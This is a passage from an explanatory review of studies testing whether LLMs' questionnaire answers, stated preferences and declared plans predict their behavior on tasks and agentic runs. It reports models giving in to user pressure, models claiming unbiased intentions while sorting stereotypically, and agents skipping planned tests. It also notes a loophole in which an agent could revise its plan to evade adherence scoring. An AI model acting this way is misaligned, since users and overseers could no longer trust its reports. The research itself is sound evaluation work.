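In one version, the model answered the questionnaire and then did the task in the same conversation. In the other, it did them in separate conversations, so it couldn't see its earlier answers during the task. The model got no instruction to be consistent. Kocielnik and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 30 personas, short descriptions of characters such as a former Olympic discus thrower, to see whether a stable identity would make the model's behavior match its answers more closely.

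The figures for behavior-specific questions below use the model's attitude to the strategy for honesty and its intention for the other tasks.

| Task | Best Big Five trait, same conversation | Specific questions, same conversation | Specific questions, separate conversations | Specific questions, separate conversations, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk-taking** | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
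| **Sycophancy** | 0.06 | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| **Honesty** | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| **Implicit bias** | −0.03 | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

Within one conversation, specific questions predicted behavior much better than broad traits on the first three tasks. Of 88 correlations between a Big Five trait and a model's behavior, only 3 were statistically significant, and 2 of those were in the opposite direction to the one predicted. With personas, the Big Five questionnaire was about as reliable as it is in people, so noisy answers don't explain why the traits predicted behavior so poorly.

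The comparison somewhat favors the specific questions, though. They named a strategy and were scored on how well the model's behavior fitted it, whereas the Big Five scores were compared with the raw behavior. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge this but defend it because specificity is the advantage they wanted to test. The table also shows the more favorable measures for two tasks. Based on the theory, perceived norms were expected to matter most for sycophancy and perceived control for risk-taking, but their correlations were only 0.19 and 0.14.

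Most of the advantage disappeared when the questionnaire and the behavioral test took place in separate conversations. For sycophancy, the correlation fell from 0.47 to about zero because the models' behavior changed, while their questionnaire answers stayed fairly similar. The models almost never gave in to the user after answering questions about independent judgment, but they gave in 43% of the time after questions about deferring and 55% of the time with no questionnaire in the conversation. The questions had acted as a mild instruction, an effect that also occurs in people and that later experiments measure directly. A company that tested for sycophancy in the same conversation as the questionnaire could conclude that its model resists pressure, then release a model that gives in more than half the time.

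The correlation for honesty stayed higher, at 0.53, but mostly because of three models. Claude 4.5 Haiku, Qwen 235B and LLaMA 3.3 70B had correlations between 0.86 and 0.97 in separate conversations, while seven others were at 0.15 or below. Across all tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

The personas made the models' self-descriptions more consistent across conversations, but the correlation did not recover in any model where it had collapsed. A model playing a discus thrower may describe itself the same way every time and still not behave that way.

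The weak result for risk-taking might be partly due to noise, as Kocielnik and colleagues suggest, because its questionnaire was the least reliable. We can estimate the effect of noise with the attenuation formula. With personas, the intention questions for the card game had a reliability of 0.52, and dividing the correlation of 0.10 by the square root of 0.52 raises it only to 0.14. Even if the record of card choices had a reliability of just 0.50, the corrected correlation would be about 0.20, so noise at these levels can't make a strong correlation look this weak.

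These reliabilities may be too high. They measure whether answers to similar questions agree, and when a model writes all its answers in one reply, the earlier answers can influence the later ones. Repeating the questionnaire in a new conversation is a stricter test. Under the ordinary settings, without personas, models' intention scores in the two kinds of conversation correlated at 0.53.

### What varies from one data point to the next

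Kocielnik and colleagues describe the models' average correlation in the same conversation (0.40 without the implicit bias task) as reaching the human level, but the human figure measures something different.

In most human studies, each data point is a person, but in this experiment all the data points behind each correlation came from a single model. Kocielnik and colleagues ran each model under 27 settings, which combined three levels of randomness, three random seeds and three short system prompts (background instructions such as "You are a helpful assistant"). Each setting appeared twice, once for each strategy, giving about 54 data points per model. The researchers calculated r for each model and then averaged across models.

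The closest human equivalent would be to ask one person to rate two opposing strategies on 27 occasions, and see whether their behavior fitted the one they rated higher. Few human studies do anything like this, and there is no reason to expect this method to give the same number as a comparison between people.

For sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias, even the 27 settings matter little. When Kocielnik and colleagues plotted the data, the points formed two clusters, one for each strategy, and the correlation mostly reflects the difference between the clusters. A model can get a high r by rating independent judgment above deference and then acting more independently, even if small changes in its stated intention don't predict small changes in its behavior. Only risk-taking showed a gradual relationship within each strategy, and it had the weakest of the three positive correlations.

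The conclusion can depend on whether the analysis looks within a single model or compares several. Within a single model, neuroticism scores had no relationship with risk-taking. Across the 11 models, those with higher average neuroticism took fewer risks, with a standardized slope of 0.63 in the expected direction. The personality questionnaire would therefore not help predict when a particular model will take a risk. It might be slightly useful for choosing between models, although 11 models is a small sample and this was one of eight such comparisons.

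Runs of the same model resemble each other, so 54 runs of one model are not 54 independent cases, and this also affects how certain the results are. The main analysis estimates the sycophancy correlation at 0.47, with an uncertainty range of 0.39 to 0.53. A second analysis that allowed for the resemblance gave a similar estimate of 0.53, but a much wider range of 0.09 to 0.98. The link is probably real within the same conversation, but its size for a new model is very uncertain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, had a correlation of −0.40 on the sycophancy task and −0.73 on honesty.

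A tester should therefore choose the unit of comparison to suit the decision, since results for one unit can't replace results for the other. Comparing models helps a buyer choose one, and comparing runs of a single model helps an operator decide which plans to trust.

### The negative correlation for implicit bias

Kocielnik and colleagues interpret the correlation of −0.59 for implicit bias as consistent with theory, although it looks like a failure of prediction. They write that people's efforts to suppress a bias can go along with stronger implicit bias, and that safety training may have produced the same pattern in models. On this reading, models that state the firmest intention to sort without bias give the most stereotyped answers.

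There are good reasons to doubt this. The paper introduces the task as a negative control, meaning that the questionnaire should not predict behavior, because implicit bias lies outside deliberate control. But it also raises the possibility of a reversed correlation. Either a result near zero or a negative one would therefore have confirmed an expectation, and only a positive correlation could have counted against the theory. The human evidence is not a close match either, since the paper puts the usual correlation between people's stated and implicit attitudes at about 0.15 to 0.25 and says it is only occasionally negative.

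A simpler explanation is the way behavior is scored. Suppose a model rates its intention to sort without bias at 6 out of 7 and its intention to sort quickly and intuitively at 3, but its sorting is equally stereotyped either way, with a bias of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its behavior then scores 0.2 for fit with the unbiased strategy and 0.8 for fit with the intuitive one. The higher intention goes with the lower score, so the correlation is negative even though the model's intention had no effect on its bias.

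The data look much like this invented example. Bias barely depended on which strategy the questionnaire had named, and it was almost identical in the same conversation and in separate ones. The points also formed two clusters, one for each strategy. When Kocielnik and colleagues instead compared changes in intention with changes in the raw bias score, which removes the step between the clusters, the correlation was only 0.16. (It was positive, but the sign can't be compared directly with that of −0.59, because raw bias and fit to a strategy run in different directions.)

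They suggest that the effect comes from differences between models, and that models that report stronger intentions are more biased overall. The slope across models was −0.03, which does not support this. It isn't strong evidence against the idea either, because averaging a model's fit to two opposite strategies cancels out most of the differences in bias.

The safest conclusion is that these models say they prefer unbiased sorting and then sort in a stereotyped way. That is a serious gap between words and behavior, but it doesn't show that the models with the firmest promises are the most biased. The paper's broader findings hold without this task. The paper counts 41 of its 77 correlations as both significant and in the direction that theory predicts, and 8 of those 41 are negative correlations for implicit bias. Without the task, the count is 33 of 66, or half.

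### Stated preferences

A preference is less specific than an intention, because someone can prefer one charity to another without deciding to give to either. Studies of models' preferences therefore show how well statements predict acts as the two match less closely.

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, had five leading models choose between two donation recipients at a time, from a set of 72. They used the choices to rank the recipients for each model, then measured the model's behavior in separate queries. Each data point was a recipient, so the correlations show whether a model treated its favorites differently.

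| What the model had to do | Rank correlation with its preferences |
|---|---|
| Advise a user which of two recipients to donate to | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Divide $100,000 between recipients | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Give donation advice without refusing | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answer reading questions correctly to win money for a recipient | 0.55 and 0.64 in two models, and none or slightly negative in three |

Asking the model "Which should I donate to?" is almost the same as asking "Which do you prefer?", which is probably why its advice matched its stated preferences almost perfectly even though it couldn't see its earlier answers. Reading accuracy has much less in common with the preference question. Even where the correlation was 0.64, the effect was tiny, with accuracy rising from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. The correlation can be that high because each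 point averages thousands of answers, which removes most of the noise and makes even a very small trend visible.

On longer tasks that required tools, Slama and colleagues found no effect of preference in any model. They tested only ten recipients per model, with 53 general assistant tasks and 16 cybersecurity tasks, and warn that they could have missed a small effect. They also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum. *Value Leakage* (2026), by contrast, found that how long models persisted at an agentic task depended on who would receive the resulting donation. Persistence may be a more sensitive measure than success, since an agent can try less hard and still finish an easy task.

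Consistent statements don't guarantee matching behavior. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single ranking fitted to each model's choices correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of its other choices between outcomes, but the paper still reports a "utility-behavior gap". As with the Big Five, a questionnaire can be very reliable and still predict the wrong thing.

How closely a model's stated values match its actions also depends on which answers the questions allow. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, with how they acted on those values in 3,000 moral dilemmas. At first the models had to choose one side every time. The study then let them answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing values in the abstract, and left those answers out of the ranking. The correlation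 rose for many models, including LLaMA 3.1 405B, where it went from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the dilemmas allowed neutral answers too, correlations dropped to around zero or below.

These changes affected only the answers the models could give, not the models themselves. Forcing a choice turns indifference into an apparent preference, which adds noise to the ranking. Leaving out neutral answers removes that noise, but it also makes prediction seem more accurate by removing the hardest cases, where the model had no clear preference. In the dilemmas, some models answered neutrally so often that too few choices remained to produce a stable ranking. The near-zero correlations are therefore not good evidence that the models acted against their values.

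Each model's correlation is also imprecise because it is based on only 16 values. A correlation of 0.2 from 16 points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6, and a correlation of 0.7 with one from about 0.3 to 0.9. The increase across many models is more convincing than any single model's correlation.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried putting each model's own ranking of values into its system prompt before presenting the dilemmas. A few models then followed their ranking more closely, but many followed it less closely, including all the Claude models tested. A ranking of 16 abstract values doesn't specify what to do in a particular dilemma, even when it is in the prompt. In earlier work they cite, the same technique improved agreement by about 23% with a set of three values but by only about 4% with a set of six.

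## Recording behavior and scoring it against the plan

Even a question about exactly the right act can seem to predict it badly if the act is recorded wrongly. Psychologists can rarely follow people around, so in many studies they ask participants some weeks later what they did. This problem nearly disappears with an AI agent, because the trajectory lists every action in order. But someone still has to decide which of those actions carry out the plan, and even careful readers disagree about that.

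### Self-reported and recorded behavior

Armitage and Conner compared 44 tests of the theory of planned behavior that used self-reported behavior with 19 that used observer ratings or records. Intention and perceived control together explained 31% of the variation in self-reported behavior (a correlation of 0.55), but only 20% in observed or recorded behavior (0.44).

The two groups of studies may have covered different behaviors, and some behaviors are harder to predict than others. In their 2011 meta-analysis, McEachan and colleagues tried to separate such differences with a hierarchical analysis of behavior type, follow-up length, age and type of measure. They also found that the theory predicted self-reports better than objective measures, but not every meta-analysis finds this difference.

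Faulty memory alone can't explain why self-reported behavior is easier to predict than recorded behavior. People forget some exercise sessions, or turn "most weeks" into "every week". If such errors are random, they should make self-reported behavior harder to predict.

A likelier cause is shared-method bias, in which two measures agree partly because researchers collected both in the same way. Someone who likes to look good may overstate their intention in January and their exercise in March. Someone else may remember the first answer and fit the second one to it. In both cases the two answers match better than the intention and the behavior did. A simple formula shows how much bias it would take:

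r with the bias = (1 − v) × r without it + v

In this formula, v is the share of the variation in each report that comes from a common habit of answering. The formula holds only if that habit is unrelated to what people really intend and do. To turn 0.44 into 0.55, v would have to be about 0.20. In a study of cheating, shoplifting and lying that Armitage and Conner describe, a scale measuring the wish to look good accounted for only 5% of the variation in intentions. A bias of that size would raise 0.44 to about 0.47. The rest of the difference would have to come from other answering habits, such as wanting to seem consistent, or from another cause.

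The clearest case of the bias comes from a 1988 study of tax evasion, which measured the same people's behavior through both self-reports and official records. Participants' attitudes and perceived norms correlated with their self-reported evasion but not with the official records, even though the researchers had taken considerable trouble to keep participants anonymous. The official records are also incomplete, since they include only detected evasion.

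Recorded behavior can also be a poor match for the behavior the intention question asked about. Williams, Michie and colleagues, in *TPB Predicts Objectively Measured Walking Behaviour, but not Behaviour Change*, had 315 patients wear pedometers and found that intention and perceived control explained about 6% of the variation in their walking. A pedometer counts every step, including unplanned trips to the kitchen, so poor compatibility may partly explain the low figure. Self-reports don't always produce a higher figure, though. Hardeman, Kinmonth and colleagues (2011), in *Theory of planned behaviour cognitions*, used both recordings and self-reports to measure physical activity in 365 sedentary adults at risk of diabetes, and the theory's measures predicted neither recorded nor self-reported activity.

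### Scoring a run against an assigned plan

An agent that planned to test its repair might run the tests that came with the project, which may not check for the bug. Liu and colleagues needed a rule for such cases because they scored 21,120 trajectories, too many to read. The trajectories came from SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix bugs in real software projects. The researchers ran it with GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small.

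SWE-agent's standard instructions contain a four-phase plan: navigate (find and read the relevant files), reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch with tests. The researchers' software labeled each action by what it did and when. Writing or running a new test counts as reproduction before the first change to the code and as validation after it. Running the project's existing tests counts as an extra phase, not as reproduction or validation.

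Two of the researchers labeled 320 actions by hand without seeing the software's labels. Their labels matched the software's almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.99 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance). This shows that the software applies the rules reliably, but not that the rules are right. For example, an agent that checks its patch only with the existing tests gets no credit for validation.

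From the labels, Liu and colleagues calculate three scores and combine them:

coverage = planned phases that appear at least once / phases in the plan

order = planned phases that first appear in the planned order / phases in the plan

extra-step score = phases in the plan / different phases in the plan or the run

overall score = (coverage × order × extra-step score)^(1/3)

If the phases are out of order, the order score uses the longest sequence that still follows the plan. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three component scores, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

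| What the agent did | Coverage | Order | Extra steps | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four phases in order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All four in order, plus the existing tests | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| All four, but reproduced the bug before navigating | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Navigated, patched and submitted | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.63 |

The last row is the bug-fixing run described earlier. It skipped two of the four planned phases, so its coverage is 0.50. It performed the other two in the right order, but its order score is also 0.50 because the formula divides by all four planned phases. Each skipped phase therefore lowers both scores. The combined score is the cube root of 0.50 × 0.50 × 1, or 0.63.

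An agent that never runs a test can still score 0.63, which looks like moderately good compliance. Almost any working agent will read a file and then edit the code, and those two phases alone earn that score if the agent does nothing unplanned. Most of the useful range of the scale therefore lies above 0.63. The score can also overstate compliance, since one trivial test earns full credit for a phase.

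SWE-agent's developers wrote this plan, so the scores measure how well an agent follows instructions. The formulas would work equally well on a plan the agent wrote itself.

### Removing, altering and repeating the plan

With the standard plan, Devstral-small consistently went through the phases in order but added others of its own. DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing (its extra-step score was 0.99) but often left phases out. Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan significantly more closely in runs that fixed the bug than in runs that failed. GPT-5 mini followed it slightly more closely in failed runs, although that difference could be chance. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction phase on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, which it also failed to fix more often. This could make following the plan look harmful when it wasn't.

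Liu and colleagues then ran the agents without the plan. Devstral-small still went through the usual phases in most runs, and GPT-5 mini went through most of the phases, presumably because the models had learned to work this way in training. A high score under the standard plan therefore doesn't show that the plan caused the behavior. To measure the plan's effect, a tester has to score runs without it against the same four phases and compare the results with those from runs that had the plan.

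All four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan, and DeepSeek-R1's number of fixes fell the most. Without it, the two DeepSeek models mostly read files and patched the code, skipping the tests. When they had the plan, they followed it less closely than the other models did, so a plan can help even when an agent partly ignores it.

Without the plan, each model also fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with it. Most of these were luck, since only 4 to 16 per model remained when the researchers kept only bugs with the same outcome in three runs of the standard plan. In those cases, the models had followed the plan and written a test to reproduce the bug, but the test was wrong, and they kept changing the code to pass it. Without the plan, they skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, though Liu and colleagues suspect that the models may have seen the solution in training.

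Agents did worse with a plan that was missing a phase than with no plan. When the plan left out only the reproduction phase, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still reproduced many bugs, but less consistently than they had with no plan, and their success fell notably. Leaving a phase out seems to have worked as a mild instruction to skip it. GPT-5 mini did much worse when the plan left out validation, which it relies on to catch its own bad patches.

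DeepSeek-R1 did worst on the altered plans, but for a different reason. When the reproduction phase was deleted, it wrote commands as plain text in 349 runs instead of in the format the software could execute. Those runs ended early, so the agent couldn't carry out the rest of the plan. Its low scores reflect this technical breakdown, and averaging them with the other models' scores would confuse two kinds of failure.

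The researchers also changed the order, telling agents to patch first and reproduce the bug afterward. Devstral-small mostly reproduced the bug first anyway. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from reading to patching, as the new plan required, but it had also tended to do that without a plan. Adding a written summary at the end changed little for three of the models. Telling agents to run the existing tests at the start made DeepSeek-V3 perform worse, probably because the long output led it to work on fixing the test setup.

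Repeating the plan every five steps helped all four models fix more bugs, but it raised the compliance score only for DeepSeek-V3. Liu and colleagues think the reminders stopped agents from drifting into side issues, such as exploring unrelated directories. The score wouldn't reflect that, because reading an irrelevant file still counts as navigation.

On a harder set of 31 bugs from another benchmark, compliance was 13% lower on average. Agents often gave up on writing new tests and checked their patches with the existing ones instead. Some of the drop may therefore come from the labeling rule, which doesn't count existing tests.

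### Plans that agents write themselves

Oota and colleagues come closer to the human studies by having agents declare their own plans. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B on household tasks in a text simulation (ALFWorld), two sets of website tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and bug fixes (SWE-bench Verified). Before starting, each model wrote a plan of a type it chose, which could be a fixed list of steps, a list to revise along the way, a hierarchy of subgoals or a set of alternatives. The agent then worked one step at a time with the plan in its context, but no software enforced the plan.

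To score a run, a program discards any text in the plan that doesn't describe an action, then searches the run for an action that matches each remaining step. A run passes only if every step has a match and the matches come in the declared order. The agent may take extra actions in between, and an action counts even if it fails. The table gives the percentage of runs that passed, from the lowest to the highest of the three models.

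| Tasks | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Household** | 22–27% | 53–92% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% | 0% |
| **Websites (Mind2Web)** | 28–45% | 62–73% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% | 4–11% |
| **Websites (WebArena)** | 42–68% | 66–85% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% | 5–33% |
| **Bug fixes** | 12–25% | 33–48% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% | 0–4% |

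In all four sets of tasks, agents that declare a long plan rarely carry out every step in order, though some of the figures for long plans come from very few runs.

These percentages depend heavily on the checker. Two people independently judged 100 of the household runs and agreed on 71, compared with about 55 expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.35. The program's kappa with each of them was 0.31 and 0.34, so it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. Oota and colleagues take this as evidence that the program has no bias of its own. The low agreement between the two people also suggests that people don't share a clear idea of what preserving a plan means.

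In one example, the agent planned to find a pillow, put it on the sofa, then find a second pillow and do the same. It went to the armchair, took the first pillow and tried to take the second as well. It then put the first on the sofa and went back for the other. Readers might disagree about whether the agent followed its plan despite a false start or tried to move both pillows in one trip.

### Why long plans fail a strict test

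An all-or-nothing test becomes harder to pass with every step, even if the agent is equally reliable on each one. If an agent carries out each step with probability p, independently of the others, it completes a plan of n steps with probability:

pⁿ

An agent with an 80% chance of completing each step will complete 33% of five-step plans and 11% of ten-step plans, a difference due only to the length of the plans.

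The same formula, applied in reverse, gives a per-step pass rate from the results, taking 4.5 and 6.5 steps as the midpoints of the two ranges. On household tasks, DeepSeek-V4 passed 36.7% of the time with 4–5 steps and 21.4% with 6–7 steps. Those figures imply per-step rates of 80% and 79%, so length alone could account for the decline. Gemma's results on Mind2Web imply 73% per step at both lengths. But on household tasks Gemma fell from 49.6% to 4.8%, which implies a drop from 86% to 63% per step, so something besides the number of steps made the longer plans harder to follow.

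The estimate is rough because steps aren't independent. An agent that never finds the mug will also fail to clean it. Harder tasks probably have longer plans, too, and the agents had at most 24 actions to finish. Oota and colleagues also report that agents preserve hierarchical plans especially badly, at 11% or less on household tasks. Those plans averaged nine or ten steps, about twice as many as the step-by-step plans, so their length may explain much of that result.

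Liu and colleagues' score, by contrast, is 0.86 whether an agent skips one step of five or two of ten, provided it does the rest in order and adds nothing. This makes the score better for comparing plans of different lengths. The strict test suits plans in which each step depends on the one before, such as safety procedures, where completing nine steps out of ten may be no better than completing none. A tester can avoid having to choose by reporting both the share of steps completed and the share of plans completed.

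### Making the agent follow its plan

Oota and colleagues also wrote software that enforces each type of plan. For a fixed list, it gives the agent one step after another and allows no changes. For a list open to revision, it prompts the agent to revise the list as it learns more. For a hierarchy, it assigns each subgoal to a separate worker. For a set of alternatives, it tries each one from the beginning and uses a judge model to pick the best attempt. The table shows success rates for DeepSeek-V4.

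| Tasks | No plan | Plan in context only | Fixed list, enforced | Agent's own choice of type, enforced | Best single type, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Household** | 44% | 48% | 56% | 72% | 92% |
| **Websites (Mind2Web)** | 6% | 4% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| **Websites (WebArena)** | 46% | 47% | 37% | 46% | 58% |
| **Bug fixes** | 38% | 36% | 37% | 42% | 44% |

The most striking result is the rise in success from 48% to 92% on household tasks, but the agent did not choose the type of plan it used. Oota and colleagues imposed that type on every task after finding that it worked best. It also has the agent try alternatives, with about three full attempts per task. The extra attempts explain only part of the gain. When the agent made three attempts without a plan and the same kind of judge picked the best one, the success rate was 53%. It was only 60% even when a task counted as solved if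 any of the three attempts worked.

When the agent chose the type of plan and the software enforced it, success on household tasks was 72%. This is the fairer test of whether agents would do better if they kept to their declarations. They did better on household tasks and bug fixes, but their success on WebArena stayed about the same.

The fixed list isolates the effect of following a plan exactly. Compared with having the plan in context, it raised DeepSeek-V4's success on household tasks by only 8 percentage points and lowered its success on WebArena by 10 points. Gemma's success on household tasks rose much more, from 15% to 52%. For DeepSeek-V4, most of the benefit seems to have come from what the other programs added, such as revising the plan or splitting up the work. The experiment is stronger evidence for building software around a plan than for following the plan exactly.

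Enforcement doesn't guarantee completion either. On bug fixes, DeepSeek-V4's hierarchical plans averaged 13.7 parts, of which it completed 2.0 per run within the limits. Yet it fixed the most bugs with this type of plan. A low completion rate can mean that the agent fell short or that the plan contained far more than the task needed.

### Changing a plan and dropping it

An agent writes its plan before it has seen much of the task, so departing from the plan is sometimes a good decision. In one household run, the agent had to heat a tomato and throw it away. Its plan listed two possibilities, a tomato in the fridge and a tomato on the countertop. It opened the fridge, then took a tomato from the countertop. Requiring it to carry out both alternatives would make no sense, and Oota and colleagues caution that plans with alternatives are not directly comparable with ordered ones.

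Some departures from a plan are reasonable, and others are failures. Suppose an agent plans to write a test for its repair. Skipping that step is reasonable if the agent finds that the project already has a suitable test. If it can't get its test to run and submits the repair anyway, it has abandoned the step. A checker that only looks for a new test gives both runs the same score. The runs differ in whether what the agent had learned by then made the step unnecessary or only inconvenient.

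Testers can distinguish a change of mind from a failure to act more easily with a trajectory than with a single questionnaire, because the trajectory shows when the agent wrote down any revision to its plan. They can see whether the agent wrote the revision before or after departing from the plan, and what it had just read.

*What is Your Agent's GPA?*, by Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), handles revised plans by scoring plan adherence and plan quality separately. Its Goal-Plan-Action framework uses separate language models to judge different aspects of a run. The adherence judge compares the agent's actions with each planned or replanned step. The quality judge assesses whether a new plan properly addresses whatever prompted the change. An agent that replaces a good plan with a careless one and then follows it should therefore score high on adherence and low on quality.

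Oota and colleagues gave their own judge a similar rule for adherence. If the agent explicitly revises the rest of its plan, the judge scores later actions against the revision. The rule is sensible, but an agent can easily satisfy it by accident. On household tasks, agents that could revise their plans completed 100% of their planned steps with all three models, while agents with fixed lists of steps completed between 86% and 93%. An agent that can change its plan after every step has little opportunity to depart from it. It could even announce that it will skip the tests, skip them, and still get a perfect adherence score.

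A tester can close this loophole by also scoring the actions against the original plan and counting the revisions. If an agent scores low against its first plan and high against its last, a person can read the reasons it gave for the changes. If it scores low against both, it departed from its plans without saying so. GPT-5 mini's tendency to skip reproducing easy bugs might belong in the second group, even where skipping was sensible. Partly because of such cases, Liu and colleagues recommend using compliance to monitor how a run is going rather than trying to maximize it.

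### Rules or model judges

Researchers disagree about whether fixed rules or model judges should do the scoring. Liu and colleagues prefer rules because judge models are expensive to run on thousands of trajectories and may give unstable scores. Jia and colleagues cite evidence that rules comparing a run with one expected sequence are too rigid and penalize other valid ways of doing a task. They acknowledge that judge models tend to overestimate success and miss details in long records, and they try to limit these errors by giving each judge only one question.

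The researchers tested the judges on records of research agents that search the web and inspect files to answer difficult questions. The adherence judge, Claude Sonnet 4 with written instructions, scored each run from 0 to 3. On 59 runs they had not used to develop the instructions, its scores correlated with human scores at 0.92. With the two middle scores merged, it matched the human rater on 86% of runs (kappa 0.77). The judge was also fairly stable, with a self-agreement of 0.83 over five repeats on the same runs, where 1 is perfect.

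A kappa of 0.77 can't be compared fairly with the 0.31 and 0.34 of the rule-based checker in Oota and colleagues' study. The rule-based checker had to decide whether a run preserved every step in order, and two people working separately could hardly agree on that. In the study that reported 0.77, the checker gave a general grade. One person assigned the human scores and a second checked them, so that study doesn't show how often two independent raters would have agreed on adherence. A fair comparison would run both methods on the same trajectories and have several people score them separately.

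The judge was less precise about individual mistakes. Human annotators marked 65 adherence errors in the 59 runs, and the judge caught 89% of them. But only 52% of the adherence errors it flagged matched the annotators' labels. Jia and colleagues point out that some of the unmatched errors were real ones the annotators had missed, so the judge's true precision is probably higher. Until someone counts those, a judge like this is better for choosing which runs a person should read than for producing a final count of broken plans.

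The harm from a false alarm also depends on whether a person or software acts on it. A developer who reads a flagged run loses a few minutes. If software stops an agent whenever the judge flags a departure, half of the interruptions might be unnecessary. For automatic stops, rules are safer when a step leaves an unmistakable trace, such as a particular test command. A judge is more useful for steps like "check that the sources agree", which an agent can carry out in many ways.

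Neither method can score a plan that wasn't recorded. Jia and colleagues also tested a coding agent and a commercial data-analysis agent, but didn't use the adherence judge on either because the agents' trajectories didn't include their plans.

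## Whether forming or stating an intention changes behavior

An agent that plans to run the tests and then runs them might have run them without the plan. Some of Liu and colleagues' agents went through the usual phases even after the researchers removed the plan. Similarly, someone who says on Sunday that she will go running on Monday, and does, might have gone anyway because a friend always picks her up on Mondays.

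Three claims about intentions are easy to confuse, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|
| An intention predicts the act | Measure people's intentions, then their behavior |
| Changing the intention changes the act | Give a random half of the group a treatment that changes their intentions, then compare the two halves' behavior |
| Asking about the intention changes the act | Ask a random half of the group what they intend, then compare the two halves' behavior |

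The correlations of 0.40 to 0.53 support only the claim that intentions predict acts. The runner's friend makes her more likely both to intend to run and to run, so the two would be correlated even if the intention had no effect on whether she ran.

### Changing what people intend

Conner and Norman describe an experiment that began about a month before a group of students started university in the UK. Researchers randomly chose which students received persuasive messages about binge drinking. Those who did had weaker intentions to binge drink than the others, and over their first six months at university they reported drinking less and bingeing less often. Because the choice was random, the two groups should have started with similar friends and habits, so those can't easily explain the difference.

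*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* pooled 47 experiments in which a treatment significantly changed people's intentions. On average, the treated and untreated groups differed by 0.66 standard deviations in intention and by 0.36 in behavior.

Behavior therefore changed only a little more than half as much as intention did. That sounds like a weak effect, but it is almost exactly what the correlation implies. If intention causes behavior in a straight-line way, and the correlation comes entirely from that, then:

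change in behavior (d) = r × change in intention (d)

With a correlation of 0.53 between intention and behavior, a change of 0.66 in intention should produce a change of 0.35 in behavior. Behavior would change as much as intention only if the correlation were perfect.

The close agreement may be partly luck, because a treatment can also change behavior without changing intentions. Of the techniques in these experiments, only incentives had a large effect on intention (a d above 0.80). Paying people to visit the gym makes them intend to go, but it also gives them a reason to go on a day when they hadn't intended to. The experiment shows that the payment increased visits, but not how much of the increase came from the intention. When Webb and Sheeran estimated this statistically, changes in intention accounted for only part of the effect on behavior. Conner and Norman suggest that some treatments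 also made people more confident that they could carry out the behavior.

We can roughly estimate the effect of intention on behavior ourselves, using another 15 experiments in which the treatment did not significantly change intentions. In those experiments, the groups differed by only 0.07 in intention but by 0.20 in behavior. The 47 successful experiments changed intention by 0.59 more and behavior by 0.16 more, a ratio of 0.27. At that rate, the 0.66 change in intention in the successful experiments accounts for about 0.18 of their change in behavior, or half of it. The two sets of experiments may have differed in other ways, so this estimate could easily be too high or too low.

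Experiments that changed intentions more also tended to change behavior more, with a correlation of 0.57 between the two effects. This fits the idea that intentions cause behavior, but a larger incentive might increase both intentions and behavior more than a smaller one would, even if intentions didn't cause the behavior.

The researchers also introduced a bias by including only experiments with a significant change in intention, because chance will have exaggerated the change in some of them. Steinmetz and colleagues (2016) pooled 70 interventions designed to change intentions and found an average change of 0.34. A health service planning a campaign should expect a change closer to 0.34 than to 0.66.

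The effect on behavior was also larger when researchers measured the behavior within 11.5 weeks and when people had more control over it. The effect was smaller for habits, such as putting on a seat belt, and for risky behaviors, which often depend on who someone is with. It was about the same for students and other people.

Changes in intention had larger effects on objective measures of behavior than on self-reports. Armitage and Conner found the reverse for correlations, but the two results are compatible. Shared-method bias, such as a habit of describing oneself flatteringly, raises the correlation between self-reported intention and self-reported behavior. In an experiment, each group contains about as many people with this habit as the other, so the habit doesn't by itself create a difference between the groups, but it adds noise that makes a real difference look smaller.

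### Weaker results for exercise

Rhodes and Dickau (2012), in *Experimental evidence for the intention-behavior relationship in the physical activity domain*, found only 11 suitable experiments. The treatments changed intention by 0.45 standard deviations (with an uncertainty range of 0.30 to 0.60) and physical activity by 0.15 (0.06 to 0.23). If the standard deviation of physical activity is two sessions a week, 0.15 is about one extra session every three weeks. Rhodes and Dickau conclude that the relationship between intention and physical activity may be too weak to matter in practice, and that correlations had probably made it look stronger than it is.

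The small benefit is disappointing, but the figures don't show that the correlations were misleading. The correlation between intention and exercise is about 0.42, so a change of 0.45 in intention should produce a change of about 0.19 in exercise, which is well within the uncertainty range.

McDermott and colleagues (2016) later pooled 25 experiments on physical activity or healthy eating and found larger changes, of 0.64 in intention and 0.41 in behavior. The change in behavior is larger than a correlation near 0.42 between intention and behavior would predict, which again suggests that some treatments also affected behavior in ways other than changing intention.

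### Asking people what they intend

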